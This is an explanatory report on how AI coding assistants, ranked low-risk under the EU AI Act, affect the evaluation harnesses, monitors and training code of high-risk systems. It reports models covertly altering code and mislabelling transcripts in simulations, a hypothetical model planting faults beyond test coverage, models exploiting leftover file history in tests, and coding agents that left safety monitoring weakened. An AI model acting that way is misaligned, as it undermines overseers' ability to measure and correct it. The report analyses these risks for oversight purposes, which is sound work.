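# Low-risk AI tools and the high-risk systems they help build, test and monitor

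## How risk tiers work and how a tool can affect another system

A risk tier is a category in a law or framework that sets how strict the rules for an AI system are. The European Commission presents the European Union's AI Act as a pyramid of four tiers, with prohibited practices at the top and systems subject to almost no requirements at the bottom. A system's tier depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider states for it. A coding assistant is an AI model that writes or changes software, either alongside a programmer or as an agent that works with little supervision. Writing software is not a dangerous use in itself, so a coding assistant tends to be near the bottom of the pyramid.

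AI developers use coding assistants on programs that test, monitor and train other AI systems, some of which could do severe harm if they failed. A tool's *downstream systems* are the systems that people build, test, train or monitor with its output. A tool has a *second-order effect* when its output changes the risk of a downstream system. A fault in the output can do this by making the downstream system more dangerous or by hiding a danger that was already there. The effect can also be good. An assistant that writes tests nobody would otherwise have had time to write lowers the risk of whatever those tests cover.

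### Why lawmakers rank systems by use

Lawmakers use risk tiers because the legal definition of AI is broad. The legal scholar Gil Gasiola points out in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025) that the AI Act's definition covers a great many applications, only some of which threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the EU principle of proportionality, a measure may not go further than its aim requires. The Commission's assessment of the draft law concluded that imposing the same burdens on every system within so broad a definition would be disproportionate. Tiers let lawmakers attach heavy duties to the systems most likely to do serious harm and leave the rest almost alone. They also help enforcement authorities send their limited number of inspectors where harm is likely.

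Risk in this sense usually combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In 2019 the German Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, proposed five levels for algorithmic systems on that basis, from negligible to "untenable" potential for harm.

Gil Gasiola describes a tier as a threshold that triggers a fixed set of rules. Someone applying the AI Act first asks whether a product is an AI system, a yes-or-no question. If it is, it must belong to a tier. Since every system needs a tier, "minimal risk" covers whatever the higher tiers leave out. A system may be there because someone considered it and found it harmless, or because nobody who drafted the lists thought of how it could do harm.

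Legislators can only judge risk in the abstract, by considering a type of system in a typical setting. They cannot account for every feature of a particular product or for where a particular customer will install it. A company can examine its own product more concretely. The AI Act combines the two methods, but Gil Gasiola adds that this makes the classification more complex and less transparent to the regulator.

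A use-based framework ranks a system by what people will do with its output, regardless of the technique inside. The same language model could sort restaurant reviews or job applications, and the framework would put strict duties only on the system that sorts applications. This approach is practical because a list of uses does not go out of date whenever engineers invent a new technique. It works best where the harm follows directly from the use, as when a sorting system wrongly rejects an applicant. The link is less direct with a coding assistant, whose output is a program that someone then installs somewhere. Any harm comes from what the program does or fails to do there.

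### Test code, monitors and training code

An *evaluation harness* is the software that gives a model test tasks, runs its answers and computes the score. It contains a grader, which is the logic that scores some aspect of the model's performance, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In a coding task, the harness might give the model a program with a known bug, let it edit the files, run tests on the result and record a pass or a fail.

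All of this is ordinary code, and it has bugs. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which models try to reproduce published research results. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grader had penalised the answer 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs to the benchmark, and with less restrictive software around the model, the score rose to 95%. Because both changes were made together, the benchmark's faults may explain only part of the increase. Errors can also raise a model's score unfairly. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by looking through the file history of earlier attempts, which should not have been there.

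A *monitor* is software that reads what a model does in actual use and raises an alert at signs of trouble. It may also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI runs a monitor over the coding agents that its own staff use, and according to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand, it covered tens of millions of sessions in its first five months. The part of a monitor that judges sessions depends on ordinary code to collect the logs, pass each session on for judgement and send the alerts to a person. If the code that collects the logs drops a session, the monitor can't check that session for trouble.

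A *training pipeline* is the software that selects data, computes rewards and updates the model. A reward is a number that scores one attempt at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A faulty harness misleads people about the model, but a faulty reward calculation changes the model itself, and repairing the code does not undo the change.

Coding assistants are already used in all this work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes how staff used early versions of that coding model to debug its own training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results. Researchers had it monitor the training run, track patterns and propose fixes. In a smaller task, the model wrote several simple text-matching rules, ran them over all the session logs from an early trial and reported how often users had reacted well or badly. A simple monitor is built from the same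 parts, although this was a product study rather than a safety check. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure that was evaluating it.

*Oversight code* here means software that tests, monitors or limits another system, including harnesses, monitors and filters that block dangerous requests.

### Introduced faults and missed faults

An *introduced fault* is an error that a tool puts into the downstream system. Suppose an online shop uses a coding assistant to write its checkout page, and the page subtracts every discount twice. The error is new and is in the product itself, and someone will eventually notice that the shop is receiving too little money.

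A *missed fault* is an existing error that the tool was supposed to detect but didn't. Suppose the shop's login page has always let people in with an empty password, and the owner has an assistant write tests for the page. The tests try a correct password and a wrong one but never an empty one, and they all pass. The assistant hasn't made the page any less secure, but the owner now has a reason to think it is secure. Anthropic's guide uses the same bug in a model exercise, and its required tests include one for an empty password and a separate one for a password field with no value.

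Safety standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment already rank software tools by whether they can introduce a fault or fail to detect one. With oversight code, the first effect leads to the second. If an assistant introduces a fault into an evaluation harness, the harness no longer catches the faults it should in the model under test.

Missed faults are the harder errors to notice, because a broken test and a safe system both produce a pass. In an invented example, one in ten versions of a program has a serious fault, and a working test catches 90% of those faults and never rejects a sound version. The test passes 91% of all versions, and about 1% of the versions it passes are faulty. If a coding mistake then makes the test pass everything, the pass rate rises to 100%, and the share of faulty versions among those that pass rises to 10%. The only outward sign is that the occasional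 failures have stopped. Even twenty passes in a row would not prove that the test was broken, because a working test would produce such a run about 15% of the time.

Engineers find broken tests mostly when a result surprises them. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task itself is most likely broken. This advice is sound for tests that developers want the model to pass. But when they test for a dangerous ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, they hope for a score of zero and so have less reason to look for a bug. On such a test, an overly strict grader like the one in CORE-Bench, which made Claude look weak at reproducing research, would make a model look safe.

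A safeguard can be missing for a long time before anyone notices. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company disclosed an eleven-month lapse in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosure, notes that Anthropic had not spotted the gap earlier and that its rating for the risk in question got worse in retrospect. The episode is not evidence about AI-written code, however.

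### Error, unread code and interference

The same fault can have different causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. The most common cause is honest error, where the assistant gets something wrong as a human programmer might. Tests and review are the usual remedy, and they work reasonably well because honest errors are not deliberately placed where people won't look.

Errors also survive because people accept code that they no longer read, so the review that would have caught a mistake is skipped or cursory. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety and capability report released with the model in early 2026, Anthropic warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". This is a forecast from people close to the work, and the company did not report how often it happens. More tests will not help much if an assistant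 also writes them and nobody reads them.

A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could also interfere deliberately. It could put a fault where the tests do not reach, and if it had also written the tests, it could choose what they covered. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe leading models that covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to shape what happened downstream. These were simulations that the researchers had set up with high stakes. They show that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in real work.

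Evidence from real work is thin and mostly reassuring. Anthropic found no sign of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that no real conversation at OpenAI in the five months reached the monitor's highest severity level, which is meant for coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the monitor. The lack of severe alerts may also mean that the monitor missed serious cases. It did flag every interaction that employees had separately reported, which shows that it was working, but that comparison can't reveal cases that both employees and the monitor missed.

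Most of the evidence on second-order effects therefore concerns honest mistakes and code that nobody read. Deliberate interference is also plausible and would be the hardest of the three to detect, but researchers know about it largely from experiments.

### The question and the cases

A framework that ranks each use of AI separately has no obvious way to account for second-order effects, such as a low-risk tool's effect on a high-risk system it helps build, test or monitor. Whether such a framework can account for them, and what could if it can't, are open questions.

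Seven cases bear on the question. The EU AI Act is the most developed tiered law, so it best shows how much a classification by intended purpose can cover. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic itself disclosed that a model had worked on the code that measured it. At OpenAI, some training runs accidentally graded models' written reasoning, which the company tries to avoid. Studies of AI-assisted programming come closest to measuring how often assistants introduce faults and how well people check the assistants' work. Three failures of conventional software illustrate the damage that can start in supporting code. The safety standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment offer a working alternative, since they rank a tool by what its faults could do to the finished product. Finally, some of the rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models,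 cover a developer's in-house use of its own models, where there may be no product on the market to classify.

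## How the EU AI Act classifies a coding assistant

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though many of its duties do not apply yet. It prohibits some AI practices. High-risk systems are the next tier down, and companies may sell them in the EU if the systems meet requirements on testing, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Article 50 adds transparency duties for some other systems, such as marking AI-generated images and text. The general-purpose models inside many AI products, including coding assistants, come under separate rules. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability.

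The EU AI Act can classify a system as high-risk on two grounds. Article 6(1) covers a system that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product. Article 6(2) covers a system whose intended purpose is among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. A coding assistant does not obviously fit either description.

### The draft guidelines and the new dates

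The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in Article 6(5). Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, none seems to have appeared. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard regards the draft as a strong sign of how the Commission will approach classification.

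The draft quotes the Act's old definition of a safety component, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed in July. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, gives the new wording.

The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties, because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. So as of December 2026, no company has to meet the high-risk requirements yet, and no court has had to apply them.

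### A monitor for a CV-screening system

Suppose a software company sells a system that reads job applicants' CVs and ranks them for employers. The company worries that the system may treat women unfairly, so it wants a monitor that compares the rejection rates of men and women each week and alerts engineers if the gap exceeds five percentage points. An engineer asks a coding assistant from another supplier to write the monitor, glances at the code and installs it.

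The assistant has introduced a fault into the monitor, which skips every application that has no score. The screening system gives no score to CVs that it rejects outright, for example because of a long career break. One week, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. The system rejects 100 men and 300 women outright, then rejects half of the remaining men and half of the remaining women. In total, it rejects 55% of the men and 65% of the women. The monitor counts only the scored applications, finds a rejection rate of 50% for both groups and raises no alert about the fault in the screening system.

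### AI systems and their intended purpose

The Act's tiers apply only to AI systems. Under Article 3(1), an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The screening system and the coding assistant both do this. The monitor, which contains the fault, only calculates two percentages and compares the difference with a limit that an engineer chose. The European Commission notes that the definition does not cover all software, or even all automated decision-making. It almost certainly does not cover the monitor, which would therefore fall outside the tiers. This is so even though an AI wrote the monitor's code, because the definition concerns how a program works.

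If the company had instead used a language model to read rejected CVs and flag the rejections that look unfair, that monitor would be an AI system and would have to go through the remaining steps.

The next step is to establish each system's intended purpose from its provider's instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documentation (Article 3(12)). A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The screening system's purpose is to rank job applicants. The assistant's purpose, if its maker describes it consistently, is to write and change software. Writing a monitor for a recruitment product is an ordinary example of that purpose, and the assistant's maker may never learn that it was used this way.

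A provider can't avoid the high-risk tier by describing its system vaguely. If its documents present the system as useful for almost anything and don't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. Banning high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help if the provider's advertisements promote them.

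This rule could make a general AI agent high-risk if its maker sells it for coding, correspondence and every kind of office work, since an employer could have it sort job applications. The classification would depend on the agent's ability to rank applicants itself, and its ability to write a faulty monitor would be irrelevant. If the maker of a competing assistant sells it only for software work and states that limit in every document, that assistant would stay in the low tier even though it could write the same monitor.

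If an employer used that software-only assistant to rank applicants, the employer would be changing the assistant's intended purpose and, under Article 25(1), would become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. This rule also concerns what a system does to applicants directly.

### The product-safety route

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product regulated by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. These laws cover lifts, toys, medical devices, cars, aircraft and many other products. The product must also be of a kind that an outside body has to assess before sale. Some of these laws let a manufacturer follow official standards instead of using an outside body, but the European Commission says this choice does not change the classification.

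Under Article 3(14), a part of a product or of an AI system is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, which the Act calls a safety function. A part is also a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

The failure test is the closest the Act comes to ranking a system by its indirect effects. The European Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance more efficient. Saving gas is not a safety function, but the software is a safety component if a fault in it could cause a fire or a build-up of carbon monoxide. Software that only plans heating times is not one, because the worst result of a fault would be a cold room or a higher bill. The Commission counts false negatives as failures, so a component can also qualify because of what it might fail to detect.

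The Commission's list of safety functions also includes supervising another system that performs one. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system in equipment for explosive atmospheres measures gas concentrations and orders a shutdown. A second AI system that checked whether the first was working would also be a safety component.

The second system qualifies because it is part of the equipment. A coding assistant that wrote the second system's code would not qualify. In the European Commission's reading, a safety component is, or is meant to be, part of the regulated product, and the assistant is not. The July amendment probably doesn't extend the category to tools used to build the product. Under its new Article 6(1b), AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety are safety components, and that sentence does not mention a product. But Article 6(1) still requires a safety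 component *of a product*, and the definition still requires a component.

The CV example fails the first condition because recruitment software is not a product under the Annex I laws. Neither the screening system nor any version of the monitor can therefore be high-risk by this route. The harm is also outside the definition, which covers danger to health, safety and property, whereas an unfair rejection violates a fundamental right. Annex III covers such harms.

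### The Annex III list and its exemptions

Annex III covers eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement, and names particular uses within each. One of these uses is the recruitment or selection of people, so the screening system is high-risk. It would still be high-risk if a recruiter made the final decision, because the European Commission treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a use is on the list.

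Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions. There are four grounds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade that each pupil has applied for.
- It improves the result of finished human work, for instance by making a text clearer without changing its conclusion.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's marking, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
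- It prepares for an assessment without making one, for instance by finding the relevant legal provisions for an official.

None of these applies to the screening system. The European Commission considers scoring and ranking more than procedural tasks, and evaluating a particular case more than preparation. The system also profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their likely performance at work. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

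The coding assistant needs no exemption, because Annex III is an exhaustive list and has no entry for writing or testing software. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of the list's eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. General coding assistants would be hard to add because they aren't intended for any one of those areas, though the Commission could perhaps add tools sold specifically for auditing recruitment software.

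The monitor is the hardest program to classify, because its status depends on its design and on what happens to its alerts.

| Design of the monitor | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules compare weekly rejection rates | Not an AI system | The code makes no inferences |
| A language model reads a sample of rejected CVs and sends engineers a monthly report | Probably not high-risk | The report does not affect any individual application |
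| A language model reads every rejected CV and sends doubtful cases back for a new ranking | High-risk | The monitor and the screening system jointly influence individual decisions |
| A language model compares recruiters' decisions with past ones and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics | High-risk | The system is used in recruitment and profiles the recruiters |

The third design is high-risk because the European Commission would treat AI systems that jointly influence an individual decision as one system. A module that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption as part of such a system. The rule also covers AI agents that work together. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons called the rule a helpful signal because it stops providers from escaping the high-risk tier by splitting a system into parts.

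The monthly report's classification is less certain. The Commission doesn't count AI components as high-risk if they are genuinely separable, enter service independently and don't contribute to a high-risk purpose. An authority might decide that checking rejections contributes to recruitment. The exemptions would then be of little use because they don't cover profiling, and judging whether a rejection was fair probably means profiling the applicant by evaluating them again.

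The rule on joint influence does not affect the coding assistant, which produces nothing while the screening system is running. It also does not suit missed faults well, because it concerns outputs that influence an individual case. In the example, the monitor caused harm by producing no output. No single rejection depended on the monitor, but an alert could have led the engineers to correct the screening rule that was rejecting so many women.

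Providers make these judgements themselves. A provider that relies on an exemption must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. A provider that concludes its monitor is not on the list does not have to register it, so authorities may not know it exists.

### Research and work before release

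Two exclusions in Article 2 matter for oversight code because developers write much of it before they release a system. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions.

The screening company can therefore test its ranking on old CVs without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exclusion in Article 2(8) would not cover a trial on current applicants, because that would be a test in real-world conditions. Article 9(8) also requires providers to test a high-risk system before selling it, against measures they have defined in advance. Once the system is on sale, the company has to answer for the tests it ran earlier. Article 2(8) does not cover the coding assistant, which is already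 on the market. Few duties apply to the assistant because it is in a low-risk tier.

A company that develops general-purpose models might use its in-house assistant to write the evaluation harness for an unreleased model. Article 2(8) probably excludes that work from the Act because it is part of testing before release. Once the model is released, no entry in Annex III makes the company responsible for the harness in the way that the screening company is responsible for its tests. Any such duty would have to come from the separate rules for general-purpose models and their code of practice.

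### What the provider would have to know

A defender of the Act could reply that the assistant's tier hardly matters, because the provider of the screening system is responsible for the result. Article 9 requires that provider to manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights throughout the system's life. Article 15 requires accuracy and resilience to errors and faults. Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and monitoring after sale. The monitor in the example is probably part of that last requirement. The company is responsible for the monitor leaving out 400 of the 2,000 applications, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

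This reply is good but incomplete. The company knows what the monitor is for and could have found the mistake with a simple test. It could have fed the monitor a made-up week of data with a ten-point gap, including some outright rejections, and checked whether an alert arrived. The assistant's maker could not have run that test because it doesn't know how its customer's logs record a rejection.

To rely on the monitor, though, the company would need to know which parts of the code the assistant wrote, whether anyone had read them properly, and whether the assistant had also written the tests. An assistant that did not realise that unscored applications were rejections could easily make the same mistake in the tests, which would then pass. The company could record these facts with little effort. But Article 17, in Osborne Clarke's copy, does not mention AI-written code, and a company could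 have respectable procedures without keeping such a record.

Other useful facts are harder for the company to obtain, such as how often the assistant makes mistakes in this kind of code and whether its maker has changed the underlying model since the last check. Only the maker is likely to have that information, if anyone does.

Article 25(4) might oblige the maker of a coding assistant to share information with the provider of a high-risk system. The provider and any supplier of AI models or tools "used or integrated in" the system must agree in writing what information and technical access the provider needs. The July amendment made breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

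It is doubtful that the coding assistant is "used in" the screening system, because the engineer used it to build a separate program that monitors the system. The second part of the same paragraph refers to tools "used for" high-risk systems, which would describe the assistant better, but it only allows the European Commission's AI Office to recommend voluntary model contract terms. On a narrow reading of "used in", the assistant's maker owes the screening company nothing beyond their ordinary contract. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

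The reply is even weaker if an employer builds the monitor. An employer that buys the screening system is a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and to put competent people in charge of oversight, but the quality management duties in Article 17 apply only to providers. Faulty code in an employer's monitor would therefore be subject to much looser rules than the same code in a provider's monitor, although it would do applicants the same harm.

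The Act does account for indirect harm after it occurs. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident includes a malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to a breach of fundamental rights law, and providers must have procedures for reporting such incidents. But a breach must be detected before it can be reported, and in the example the monitor was meant to detect it.

The gap is therefore smaller than you would expect from the assistant's low-risk classification, at least where the downstream system is high-risk and its provider builds the oversight code. That provider is responsible for the code, but the Act gives the provider no clear right to information about the tool that wrote it.

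### The case against a wider category

EU lawmakers have recently worried more that the high-risk category includes too much. In a recital to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, they explained that the old definition of a safety component was unclear and could extend the category further than the risks justified. Under the new Article 6(1a), systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission likewise defends the narrow list of uses in Annex III as proportionate.

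The concern is even more serious for general tools. If 1% of software projects involve a high-risk system and an assistant works on 500 unrelated projects, the chance that at least one of them involves a high-risk system is more than 99%. If remote effects decided the tier, a tool's tier would therefore depend largely on how many customers it had. Almost every popular coding assistant would be high-risk, and so would AI features in the search engines, spreadsheets and email programs that engineers use at work.

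The requirements would also be hard to apply. A provider must test a high-risk system against thresholds that suit its intended purpose. This is feasible for a system that ranks applicants. But a coding assistant's purpose is to write software, which might be a restaurant's menu page or a monitor for discrimination, and no single error rate is right for both. Heavy duties might also lead small companies to stop using coding assistants and lose the tests that the assistants write.

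These arguments are strong against moving coding assistants into a higher tier, but much weaker against asking more of a company that uses one for a critical job. The screening company could, for instance, be required to record which parts of its oversight code an AI wrote and to show that the monitor detects a fault planted on purpose. Neither duty would affect the restaurant. Safety engineers already do something similar when they qualify a tool for one particular use.

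Article 4, on AI literacy, is currently the closest the Act comes to a general duty on companies that use coding assistants. Since July 2026 it has required them to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level of it.

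## Claude Opus 4.6 and the code that evaluated it

The AI Act lets companies decide how much to record about AI-written oversight code. Anthropic published a short record of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its staff had debugged the model's evaluation software using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, running on Opus 4.6 itself. The same model was therefore both the coding assistant and the system being evaluated.

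### What Anthropic disclosed

Section 1.2.4.4 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 is a single paragraph on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". Staff were short of time and used the model extensively for debugging, analysing results and fixing issues. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the software that measures its capabilities. The paragraph does not specify which code the model changed, how much of that code a person read, or whether any changes affected a score.

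Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk was small. It considers models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason depends partly on tests, which a misaligned model might have tampered with. But one corrupted test harness could not have produced all the evidence, which also included reports from staff who had tried the model, a review of training data, studies of the model's internal workings and tests by outside organisations.

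The larger weakness is that both reasons concern only deliberate interference. A model with no bad intentions can still make a mistake when it edits a grader in a hurry. Anthropic did warn that teams may come to accept code changes they don't fully understand, or rely on a model for tasks that affect the integrity of an evaluation, and this warning applies to such mistakes. Anthropic said it was monitoring this risk and developing mitigations, but did not describe them.

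Anthropic's later system cards give the subject less space. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, published later in February, has conclusions on autonomy, weapons and cyber risks but no counterpart to section 1.2.4.4. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, has no separate section on the subject either, although its alignment chapter includes Claude's review of the assessment.

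The later cards do report specific errors. After improving its detection of cheating, Anthropic lowered Sonnet 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 74.72% to 74.01%. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The card had described a change to the grading of one benchmark, but the published scores came from runs that did not yet include it. Both errors were minor, but the second is more relevant to oversight code because whoever wrote the description was mistaken about which version of the grader had produced the scores.

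A more serious fault affected the environments in which Anthropic tests models' hacking abilities. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Whoever set up those environments, the case shows that faulty test infrastructure can produce a wrong score and can also let a model do harm during the test.

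Another developer, OpenAI, disclosed in October 2026 that agents doing routine engineering had left safety monitoring weakened or absent (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*).

### What depended on the scores

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy at the time, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under level 3.

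Anthropic calls most of the tests behind these decisions rule-out evaluations. If a model scores below the threshold, the company can conclude that it doesn't yet have the ability being tested. A score above the threshold doesn't prove that the model has the ability, but the test can no longer rule it out. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide based on all the evidence. Because a high score leads to more investigation and a low one can end it, a harness that wrongly lowers scores is more dangerous than one that wrongly raises them.

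Two of Opus 4.6's scores fell close to the marks. On 45 difficult programming tasks, it solved 21.24 on average, against a mark of half, or 22.5. If the harness had wrongly failed the model on an average of 1.3 tasks per run, the true average would have been above the mark. On a long virology task, the model scored 0.79 against a mark of 0.8. There is no sign that either score was wrong, and neither affected the outcome, because Anthropic had already met the requirements attached to the programming threshold, and the virology mark related to level 3, which the company was applying anyway.

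The most contested decision concerned research automation. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Opus 4.6 had scored above most of the cutoffs on the relevant tests, so the tests could no longer rule the ability out. Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions of the model and on a survey that asked 16 technical employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible.

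Anthropic contacted the five who had said yes. Some of their other answers were hard to reconcile with that view. Each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported the result as none out of 16. It did not describe similar conversations with the other eleven, whose answers had favoured its conclusion. A survey of 16 of the developer's own employees is weak evidence, but a bug in an evaluation harness could not have changed its result.

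The decision made little practical difference. Crossing the threshold would have required level 3 security, which was already in place, and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from misaligned goals. Anthropic prepared a report on sabotage risk anyway. By May 2026 it was taking this approach more generally, saying that whether a model has crossed a threshold is "less load-bearing" if the necessary safeguards are already in place. This is a good defence against faulty harnesses, since safeguards that don't depend on a score stay in place when the score is wrong. But it takes a lot of resources, and it works only for safeguards that the developer already knows how to build.

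Automated tests mattered more for the next model, Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released under level 3 largely because its automated scores were at or below those of Opus 4.6. A harness fault introduced between the two rounds of testing could have made Sonnet 4.6 look weaker than it was, though a fault that lowered both models' scores equally would not have affected the comparison.

### A timeout bug near a threshold

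Suppose a developer's policy requires an extra safeguard for any model that solves at least 50% of 200 test tasks. A new model solves 110 of them, or 55%. The test harness sometimes hangs, so an engineer asks a coding assistant to add a time limit. The assistant's code starts the clock when a task joins the queue instead of when the model begins work. On 12 tasks, the model reaches a correct solution after the time limit, so the harness records a failure. The score drops to 98 out of 200, or 49%, and the safeguard does not apply.

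Only 6% of the results are wrong, and the report to management looks normal. How much the error matters depends on how far the model's score is from the threshold. If the model had solved 150 tasks, the same bug would have left it with 138, or 69%, and the safeguard would still apply.

Bad luck could also put the score below 50%. If the model had a 55% chance of solving each task independently, it would solve fewer than 100 about 7% of the time even with a perfect harness. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by averaging several runs, but that does not remove the effect of the timeout bug, which lowers the score in every run.

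Anthropic ran 30 trials of each of its research-automation tests and in most cases reported the best result instead of the average. This makes it unlikely that a bug that spoils a few attempts at random will hide what the model can do. It doesn't help with a bug that always spoils the slowest solutions, which may well be those to the hardest tasks.

### How far harness settings move a score

The invented bug lowers the model's score by six percentage points. Anthropic's engineers found an effect of the same size by accident, when their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer, did not match the public leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability.

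The cause was a setting for memory and processing power. The benchmark recommends an amount of each for every task. Anthropic's system guaranteed those amounts but shut a task down the moment it used more, so a brief spike in memory could end an attempt that was going well. The leaderboard's system enforced the limits less strictly.

The engineers then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with the same harness under six resource limits, from strict enforcement to none. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and the score rose by six points. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut errors to 2.1%, but the score barely moved, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost four. With the extra memory, the model could use methods that the stricter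 limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages.

This is partly reassuring about the timeout example. A harness error on 12 tasks out of 200 will usually remove fewer than 12 successes. If the errors struck at random and the model would otherwise solve 55% of tasks, it would lose six or seven successes and still score above 50%. The bug in the example does more damage because it affects only tasks that the model has solved. But the engineers' results above three times the recommended amount show that a setting can change a score without causing any errors, so checking for crashes would not reveal the change.

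Memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times as much raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than three points unless the test settings are known to match. Comparing a score with a threshold needs the same caution, because someone chose the threshold under particular settings.

The software around the model can matter more than the hardware. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when Anthropic tested it with a standard harness and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. In one of the research-automation tests, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of code run faster. Its best speedup was 190-fold with the standard supporting software and 427-fold with an experimental version. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup, a level the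 model passed only with the experimental software.

Faults in the tasks also lower scores. In May 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. Some relied on outside software that had since changed, and some allowed too few resources for a valid solution to finish. In one task, the instructions specified one database language and the tests required another. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1% from the repairs, the largest gain the maintainers reported for any combination of agent and model. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, are broken, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

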